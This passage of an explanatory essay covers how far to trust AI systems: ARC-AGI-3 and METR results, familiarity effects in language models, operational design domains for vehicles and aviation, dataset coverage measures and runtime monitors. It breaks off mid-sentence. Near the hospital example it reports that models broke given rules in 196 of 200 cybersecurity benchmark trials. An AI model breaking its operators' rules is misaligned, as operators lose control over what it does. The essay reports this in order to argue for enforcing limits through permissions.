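The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation built the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to achieve it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent earlier in 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version and 99.9 per cent on another version,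 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On that other version, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

This result is hard to explain as recall of similar examples, because Astra worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim this, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and so lack the open-endedness of the real world.

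Models have also improved at everyday tasks. OpenAI asked users to describe tasks they wanted help with, such as budgeting or finding a flat, and what a good result would look like. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that OpenAI's December 2025 model scored 49.3 per cent on this test and GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent. OpenAI designed the test and chose which of its own models to compare.

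Mathematics supplies the most striking examples, because the proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. Zvi writes in *AI #196*, a newsletter of 26 November 2026, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Readers can therefore rely on the checker and need to trust the model very little, but few other jobs have a checker that good.

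### Two scores from one model

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came out on the same day. They differ because ARC Prize connected the model to the games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit in the model's memory.

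| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting moved the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters in July, when it roughly tripled Sol's score by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations, as reported in its *How enabling two settings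 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Because the scores differ, any statement of where the model works should include the harness. A hospital that connects Astra to its records through software it built itself can't assume it will get the performance in the right-hand column, even if the model and the task are the same.

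### The price of reliability

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length here means the time a person takes, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

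In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The horizon at 80 per cent reliability is far shorter. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives a little over three hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four.

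Many users would need much better than 80 per cent. Suppose the two horizons are exactly 16 and four hours. METR's type of curve, drawn on a logarithmic scale of time, then has a simple form:

chance of success = 16 / (16 + t)

where t is the length of the task in hours. A four-hour task gives 16/20, or 80 per cent, as it should. To reach 90 per cent, the task can take no more than about 1 hour 47 minutes. To reach 99 per cent, it can take no more than about ten minutes. If the 80 per cent horizon is really three hours, the figure for 99 per cent falls to under four minutes.

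Nobody has measured these last figures. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, which gives advocates of broad training a good reply. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update of November 2026 found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the ten-minute horizon would reach 16 hours in about two years. This reply assumes that the trend continues and that the curve keeps its shape.

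The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to whether a model will fail at it. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94 per cent of the time. But retrying doesn't help with tasks the model always fails, and the user may not know which tasks those are.

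The kind of work seems to matter more. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that recent models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model for a correct program or proof, but not for a good choice of research topic.

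Records of real work show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis.

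Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. These horizons aren't directly comparable with METR's. METR's testers came to each task without background knowledge, so a task that took them two hours might take an experienced employee much less time. METR's tasks are also tidier than office work. For both reasons, a user who applies METR's chart directly to their own job will expect too much.

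*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on difficult work in 11 fields, from chip design to finance, and the best model scored 12 per cent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, says that every model scored zero in law. Yet in OpenAI's announcement of Astra, the head of applied research at Harvey, a company that sells AI for lawyers, praised the model for approaching legal work like a discerning lawyer. Both can be true, since a model can spot an unsupported assumption in a contract and still fail a long assignment that requires it to find the right documents first. "Legal work" is therefore too broad a category to use as a limit on where a model can be trusted.

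### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Researchers noticed early on that language models do better on tasks that resemble common text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that because these models first learn to predict the next word from the words before it, they should be more accurate when a task is common in their training text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.

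They tested the idea with ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A program that followed the decoding procedure would do equally well on both, because the steps are the same. GPT-4 also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts that are no harder to calculate.

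These results no longer reflect what current models can do. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length, it did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely sequence of words. This kind of limit is harder for users to see than snow on a road, because two requests can look equally simple and differ only in how often people have written something similar.

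*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reasoning step by step ("chain of thought") lets a model generalize beyond its training distribution. Nobody outside the major companies knows exactly what their models were trained on, so the researchers trained their own models on data they fully controlled. The data contained only short strings of letters and two operations on them. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that LAMP becomes YNZC. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that LAMP becomes AMPL. The models had to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate step.

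The models always answered correctly on combinations they had been trained on. In one test, the researchers trained them on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. Only 0.01 per cent of the complete responses were correct, although the training combinations had included that operation. The models wrote the intermediate step correctly and then gave the wrong answer. In another test, models trained on the operations in one order were tested on the reverse order. They always gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect it, but always wrote the wrong intermediate step. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

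The obvious objection is that these models had nothing like broad training. The main experiments used small models trained from scratch on artificial exercises, and training on only two operations is unlikely to teach a model what "do it again" means in general. Zhao and colleagues partly answered this by fine-tuning two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same exercises, and found similar trends. Those models had already been trained on a wide range of text, but they are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and fine-tuning on a narrow exercise can itself make a model's behaviour narrower.

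One of the paper's own results supports broad training. When the researchers added examples of the missing combination during further training, about 15 in every 100,000 were enough for the models to learn it quickly. If so little exposure is enough, a model trained on a large part of the internet may have few gaps that matter. The paper's theoretical bound on error doesn't settle the question. The bound rises with the distance between training and test cases, but when the two don't overlap, it is consistent with any error rate from zero to 100 per cent.

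Astra's performance on games it had never seen is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of this research, that models only reproduce patterns from training. The 2026 results better fit the weaker reading, that performance depends on familiarity in ways users can't easily see. Models now handle many new tasks when they can explore and check their progress, but their performance is still uneven when they can't.

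### Dates and undisclosed data

Every model is also limited in time by its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If a health authority halves the recommended dose of a drug a month after the cutoff, the model will give the old dose as fluently as it gives facts that are still correct. Connecting the model to a search engine helps, as long as it searches when necessary and uses the new source over what it learned in training.

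A model's published training cutoff can mislead, because its knowledge of different subjects can end at different dates. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compared models' familiarity with dated versions of the same documents and found that the effective cutoff for a subject was often earlier than the developer reported. This was partly because new snapshots of the web contain many old pages. A model with a June cutoff may therefore know a subject mainly as it stood two years earlier.

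Many models have public training cutoffs, but the other limits of their training data aren't public. A hospital that had the training images of an X-ray program could count how many came from children or from a particular scanner. The makers of the leading language models don't release their training data, and Zhao and colleagues say this is why nobody can properly measure how far a question lies from what such a model has learned. This secrecy also makes good test scores harder to interpret, because a model may have seen the questions during training. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a rural clinic couldn't learn from a list of the main sources how many of the documents concerned patients like its own.

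People who want to apply the statistical view to a language model therefore have to test the model to find its limits. Testing is slower than reading a description of the data, and it covers only the kinds of questions that testers thought to ask.

### An operating domain for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a car's ODD, but its users can set limits on what they ask it to do. An early proposal of this kind, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), recommended that developers publish a short document with each model. The document would state the model's intended and out-of-scope uses and report test results separately for different groups and conditions.

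A maker can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the organisation that deploys it is better placed to write the limits. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft letters to family doctors when patients go home. Its domain might look like this:

| Limit | Permitted | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Draft discharge letters for adults, which a doctor checks and signs | Decline and refer the request to a doctor |
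| Tested task family | Wards where doctors have checked 300 drafts and found no dangerous error | Doctors write the letters and collect test cases |
| Facts that change | Doses and guidelines from the hospital's current database | Leave a blank and alert the doctor |
| Version and harness | The model version, settings and connecting software used in the test | Repeat the test before use |
| Tool permissions | Read this patient's record and save a draft | The records system blocks the action |

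By the 3/n rule, the 300 clean drafts suggest that the rate of dangerous errors on a ward is at most about 1 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on how carefully doctors read the drafts. The fourth row matters because suppliers replace models quickly. According to Zvi's newsletter, OpenAI had released newer versions of Astra and Sol by late November, less than three months after Astra first appeared.

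The last row differs in kind from the second. Tests show what a system can do well, but its operator decides what it is authorised to do and can enforce that decision. The GDPx results show how easily people can confuse the two. According to Tamindir, safety filters lowered the scores of Astra and of the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, and Astra would have come first if the three fields in which the filters intervened were excluded. A low score in biology may therefore mean that the maker has blocked the model from helping, even if it is able to.

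Written instructions are a weak way to enforce such a decision. Tamindir also reports that in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in the same benchmark, models broke at least one rule they had been given. An instruction not to prescribe may fail, so the hospital should deny the model access to the prescribing system.

Permissions of this sort let the hospital gain some benefit from broad training. It could let the model draft letters for a new ward before anyone has tested it there, as long as a doctor checks every draft against the record and no letter is sent unsigned. The shuttle's passengers have no such protection, because nobody can review a decision to brake before it takes effect.

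## Whether a written domain can be made to match a dataset

An ODD lists conditions in ordinary language, such as "light rain". A camera-based model receives the scene as an array of numbers, and it has learned which patterns in such arrays go with which answers. Limiting trust to the declared domain and limiting it to the training data therefore amount to the same rule only if the written conditions and the learned patterns correspond to the same situations. If engineers can make them match, a regulator who approves a written domain also knows what the model has learned there. Otherwise, a system can be inside its ODD but in conditions beyond its competence.

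### Where the two limits disagree

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the two limits as regions on a diagram. The whole diagram, W, is everything the system could meet in the real world. Region C is the ODD, and region M is the part of it that the model has learned. M only approximates C, and a detector of European traffic signs shows how the system can fail in three places:

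- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C, because the makers developed the detector for the European market.
- A rare European sign that appears in very few training images lies inside C but outside M. The ODD includes it, but the data are too thin for the model to learn it.
- Some signs fall into gaps within M, which the diagram labels B. Here the data were adequate, but the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the model failed to learn one particular sign.

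More images may close the gap in the data, but the gaps labelled B require a different model or different training. At Level 5, the ODD is the whole world, so every failure to recognise something would be one of these two kinds of gap.

A model can also learn conditions that lie outside its ODD. The engineers of the hospital shuttle might train its detector on rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, although the shuttle normally runs only in rain of up to 5, so that the declared limit is well within the range of the training data. Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* exceptionally allows a few ranges in the domain of a machine-learning component to be wider than those of the operation it serves, if this improves performance. At worst, users lose some service in conditions the model has learned. Conditions inside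 the ODD that the model never learned are far more dangerous, because they trigger no fallback.

### The case against human categories

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper for the SAFECOMP safety conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that engineers rely too heavily on domains written in human terms. Such domains work for ordinary machines. Engineers can build a pump to run within a temperature range, a simple sensor can check that the temperature stays within it, and the operator understands the surroundings much as the designers did. A neural network, however, works from arrays of numbers and has no such understanding.

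One of Ryan and McDermid's examples is a photograph of street art on a building, which an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. Another is the 2018 death of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. An automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, lost the information about the person's path, and failed to warn the distracted safety driver. Ryan and McDermid argue that a tighter ODD, more unusual test cases and more training data would at best "plug a few more holes", and might give engineers false confidence.

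One proposal is for engineers to use the human description to design the model and then probe the trained model to find out where it actually works. Safety analysts would look for ways to contain each gap between the description and what the model can handle, and engineers would retrain the model only if a gap was serious and nothing else dealt with it better. The analysts would also stop assuming that fog is hard for a classifier just because it is hard for people.

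The street art supports this argument better than the crash does. Nobody listing weather and road types would think of murals. But a person pushing a bicycle is easy to describe in human terms, and a test plan could have included one, so the crash may be better evidence of an incomplete list than of the wrong kind of list. The proposal also still partly relies on human categories, because analysts would have to put whatever they found inside the model into words before they could use it. Each retraining might change the model's real limits and force them to start again. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

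### Describing the domain through its data

Engineers who want to keep the written domain have tried to define it in terms that can be compared with data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an aviation ODD as a region whose axes are measurable quantities. These cover the aircraft's surroundings (such as air temperature), its operation (such as speed and altitude) and its health (such as whether a sensor has failed). Engineers then classify each data point by its position in the region.

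The example is an invented flight envelope, the set of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft may fly. A component containing a learned model handles take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the local speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs from below sea level to train the model, so the engineers start the model's domain at 0 feet. The component's domain can still extend below sea level, as long as something other than the model handles take-offs there.

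| Kind of data | Position in the model's domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One quantity at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several quantities at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at sea level |
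| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | An altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside only because the domain lacks a quantity that matters | A normal speed and altitude in unusually warm air |

Outliers can show that the domain itself is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so an airline that flew them would soon record speeds outside the domain. The engineers would then have to exclude cargo aircraft from the domain or raise its speed limit to Mach 0.5.

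Novelty is the hardest kind to deal with. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model trained in cooler air may receive a Mach number that looks normal and give an answer suited to different conditions. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect such cases in flight. If engineers had known how to detect them, they would have added air temperature to the domain, and the cases would no longer be novel. The method therefore lets engineers describe a mismatch exactly, but it still depends on them choosing the right quantities. The paper analyses its example without training a model.

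### Deriving the domain from the data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the usual order. They start with recorded data and calculate the domain from them. Each recorded set of conditions becomes an anchor with a bell-shaped curve around it, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of any new set of conditions x is

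α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

where α₁(x) is the height of the first anchor's curve at x, and so on for all N anchors. Conditions belong to the domain if their score reaches a threshold. Suppose some new conditions get 0.6 from one anchor, 0.5 from another and nothing from the rest. Their score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so they are inside the domain if the threshold is 0.7.

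Engineers decide what share of genuine cases they will accept excluding by mistake, then use held-back data to set the threshold. If they also have examples they know lie outside the domain and one scores too high, the program repeatedly narrows the curve that contributes most to that example's score until the score is low enough.

The curves can exclude gaps in the data that simpler shapes would include. If a dataset contains temperatures from −10 to 0 degrees and from 20 to 30, the smallest simple shape that encloses all the points also includes 10 degrees, for which there are no data. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on artificial problems and a real aviation case, and proved that the volume of the calculated domain converges under stated assumptions. They chose not to draw the boundary with a neural network because the network would have needed its own ODD.

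A domain calculated in this way matches the dataset almost by definition, but the model may still perform badly inside it, as in the gaps that Hodge and colleagues label B. The calculation also cannot show that the data omit something important. An expert can list wheelchair users among the people a shuttle will meet even if the dataset contains none, but a program given only the dataset cannot. The domain also depends on what people chose to record. If nobody logged air temperature, the domain has no temperature axis, and the take-off in warm air still falls inside it. The method seems most useful as a check on an expert's list, because wherever the two differ, engineers should either collect more data or remove a condition from the ODD.

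### Tracing conditions to images and back

Rabe's 2026 summary of a doctoral project, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, links datasets and operational design domains (ODDs) through scenarios. Each scenario combines the vehicle's possible movements, other road users or aircraft and their possible movements, and an environment, such as a motorway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical rules remove meaningless combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles. Engineers then match each remaining scenario with the images or recordings that show it.

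Engineers can follow the links in either direction, from "wheelchair user at dusk" to every image of one, or from an image to the part of the ODD it supports. Rabe proposes checking that every scenario has some data, that each has enough, and that the data are spread over the scenarios without bias. Engineers collect more data for scenarios that fail a check and can delete images that belong to no scenario.

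According to the abstract, the process allows developers to shrink a dataset substantially without losing performance, but the paper gives no numbers to support this. It lists tests on three well-known driving datasets (KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes) among its next steps. The proposal is a sound way to record which scenarios a dataset covers and would make a missing one easy to find, but its effect on a model's accuracy is unknown.

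### Counting the combinations

Checking that every scenario has data becomes difficult as soon as conditions combine. Suppose an ODD has eight attributes, such as rain, light and road surface, and engineers divide each into five values. The number of full combinations is

5⁸ = 390,625

A dataset of 100,000 images can cover at most 100,000 of these combinations, or 26 per cent, and only if no two images show the same one. Real datasets cover far fewer because most images show common conditions.

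Engineers can require a dataset to cover every *pair* of values rather than every combination, as in the shuttle's tests. Eight attributes with five values each form 28 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so there are 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of values to cover. Each image covers 28 of them, and 50 well-chosen images are enough to cover all 700.

Those 50 images cover at most 40 per cent of the possible combinations of three attribute values. The eight attributes form 56 groups of three, each with 125 combinations of values, which makes 7,000 triples. Each image covers 56 triples, so 50 images cover at most 2,800. A dataset with full pairwise coverage may therefore contain no wheelchair user in heavy rain at dusk. Pairwise coverage also requires only one example of each pair, and it does not measure whether the model handles that example correctly.

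Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, aim instead to cover every full combination of values, and keep the number manageable by removing combinations that cannot matter. They tested this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It uses five quantities: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 steps gives 55,296,000 combinations.

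The researchers then assumed that the other aircraft flies level and left out the previous advice, which cut the number to 192,000. Next they used the laws of motion. Their aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, and they count an altitude difference of 100 feet or less as a conflict. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that can still lead to a conflict is therefore

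h = 100 + (3,200/60) × τ feet

up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet. With ten seconds left this is about 633 feet, so the engineers can ignore larger differences. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, 60 per cent fewer than 192,000.

An existing file of 1.97 million rows of simulated data covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6 per cent. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it shows that a large dataset can have little variety. The program also lists the missing combinations, and engineers can turn each one into a new simulation.

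The researchers say that their reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety. This is fair for the step based on the laws of motion, as long as the other aircraft flies level. The much larger cut, from 55 million combinations to 192,000, came from assuming level flight and ignoring the previous advice. Real aircraft climb and descend, and the previous advice is one of the system's inputs. An authority could accept the 192,000 combinations as covering a narrower domain, but it would have to write "the other aircraft flies level" into the ODD.

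### Getting the proportions right

A dataset can cover every condition and still contain them in the wrong proportions. In August the same team addressed this problem with Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. For each quantity in the ODD, engineers first state how often they expect each range of values to occur. They use real-world data if they can, and otherwise simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement. They then measure how far the dataset departs from this target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

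D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the target share of each range and Q(x) is its share in the data. Suppose a city has rain half the time, but 90 per cent of a dataset's images show clear weather. With natural logarithms, D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating 0.5 or more as a failure and less than 0.05 as excellent.

They also calculated a second measure, Cramér's V, for which a failure starts at 0.4. Both measures replace the chi-squared test, a standard check that EASA mentions. With datasets this large, that test rejected even a quantity whose distribution was almost exactly right. The results for the vertical system, and for one quantity from a related horizontal system, were mixed:

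| Quantity | Ranges with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Altitude difference | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Relative heading (horizontal system) | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The altitude data filled nearly all the ranges, but most of the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other, whereas the target spread them over 2,800 feet in each direction. This is a failure by one measure and good by the other, so an applicant who could pick the measure afterwards could determine the result. The choice of target matters just as much, and the researchers based theirs on expert judgement. In April they had declared a range of only 1,500 feet for the same system. They adjusted the numbers freely because they wanted to demonstrate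 a procedure, but in a real application such choices would decide whether the data matched the domain.

### What EASA asks for

The second edition of EASA's guidance, from 2024, sets out objectives that connect the ODD to the data at each stage:

- Developers should define the quantities that make up the component's ODD and trace them to the conditions of the whole operation (objective DA-03).
- They should set requirements for the data, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of training, validation and test sets (DA-04). EASA expects to apply the rule on independence more strictly to more critical systems.
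- Experts should review whether the quantities, their ranges and the relations between them are correct and complete (DA-07).
- Developers should collect data in accordance with the ODD (DM-01).
- The test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" (DM-08).

Stefani and colleagues write in their August paper that developers would be expected to cover every pair of values under another objective, LM-16. Their April method is much stricter because it requires every full combination. EASA also wants developers to specify how the system will monitor its ODD and detect unfamiliar inputs. It does not say how much coverage is necessary, and the researchers themselves suggested the pass marks for the two measures.

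These objectives are guidance, not yet law. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published proposed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. EASA says they respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the rule that data must reflect the setting in which the system is used. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also released a new version of its guidance that covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and more advanced automation.

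### Five numbers and three million

Matching works best for a system like VerticalCAS, because the axes of its domain are the model's inputs. Altitude difference, for example, is the same number in the ODD and in the data, so Ryan and McDermid's objection has little force. Engineers can divide the domain into small boxes, list the empty ones and fill them by simulation. They still have to test whether the model gives the right answer throughout each box and, as the example of air temperature shows, include every quantity that matters.

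A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and nobody can divide all the possible photographs into boxes and fill every box with examples. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Engineers instead have to count boxes defined by human labels, such as "heavy rain, dusk, wheelchair user", and each box contains an immense variety of pictures. EASA accepts that some conditions in computer vision need a "semantic approach", which defines them by what the picture shows. Stefani and colleagues warn that the model may group inputs differently in its internal representation, treating two very different inputs as almost the same or two similar ones as very different.

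EASA also allows engineers to add properties that software can measure, such as brightness, contrast and blur. These make the domain more exact for conditions that affect the whole picture, such as darkness or a vibrating camera. They don't help specify what the picture contains, such as the patient with the drip stand.

For images, missing data is much better evidence that a system shouldn't operate in some condition than plentiful data is that it should. If the shuttle's makers have no pictures of wheelchair users at dusk, they have good reason to stop the service before dusk. With 500 such pictures, they could begin measuring how often the detector misses a wheelchair user at that hour.

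## Whether a system can tell that it has left its domain

A limit on a system's use protects people only if something detects when the system crosses it. The hospital shuttle can use its clock to detect sunset, but ice and unfamiliar road users are harder to recognise. A runtime monitor can check whether the declared conditions hold, whether an input resembles the training data, or whether the model's answer is safe to use.

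### Conditions, inputs and answers

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of these checks to a different type of monitor.

An ODD monitor compares measurements, such as the reading of the shuttle's rain gauge, with the declared limits. It usually consists of plain rules, so engineers can verify it like any other software, but it has to interpret the readings correctly. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. A shuttle with that fault could read a mild 20 °C as 20 °F, well below freezing, and stay in the depot.

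An OOD monitor compares each input with the training data. It could flag a road covered in volcanic ash even if nobody had thought to list ash. Dario and colleagues define it as a monitor that examines only the input, before the model produces an answer.

The last type of monitor examines what the model does with the input. Dario and colleagues call it an out-of-model-scope monitor. A model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly, which differs from the training distribution because a model can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. Warning signs include low confidence, unusual activity inside the network, and answers that change from one video frame to the next. The test car in Tempe showed this kind of sign when it kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.

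Engineers often check an ordinary machine's readings against a second source, such as a separate pressure gauge. Dario and colleagues explain that this is hard in computer vision, where there is often no good alternative to a neural network for identifying what a picture shows.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors on a program that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a cone-shaped region of the approach. The cone ran from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also limited the aircraft's tilt and heading.

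The researchers started with 12,212 synthetic training images from a public dataset. Only 64 per cent lay inside the cone, another mismatch between a written domain and its data, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then trained a small object detector to draw a box around the runway. They counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two covered.

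Each monitor was simple:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. It could not check the weather, because the dataset contained no information about it.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor recorded the scores that the detector produced in training when it was right, and drew boundaries around them. It rejected an answer whose scores fell outside every boundary.

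The test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector made a mistake on 20.2 per cent of the images. Every column in the table below except the last gives percentages of the whole test set.

| Monitor | Mistakes stopped | Mistakes let through | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
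| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, since together they stopped about half the mistakes and none stopped even a quarter alone. But the last column shows that the ODD and OOD monitors barely improved on random rejection, where about 20 per cent of the rejected images would be ones the system had got wrong. Together, the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images and stopped 48 per cent of the mistakes, while rejecting the same share at random would have stopped 41 per cent. The error rate among images that passed every monitor was still 17.7 per cent.

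The ODD monitor still served a purpose. It enforced a boundary beyond which the developers had made no claim, although in this test the detector happened to work nearly as well outside that boundary.

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the same test images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not notice any of this, since the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The other two gave very different results:

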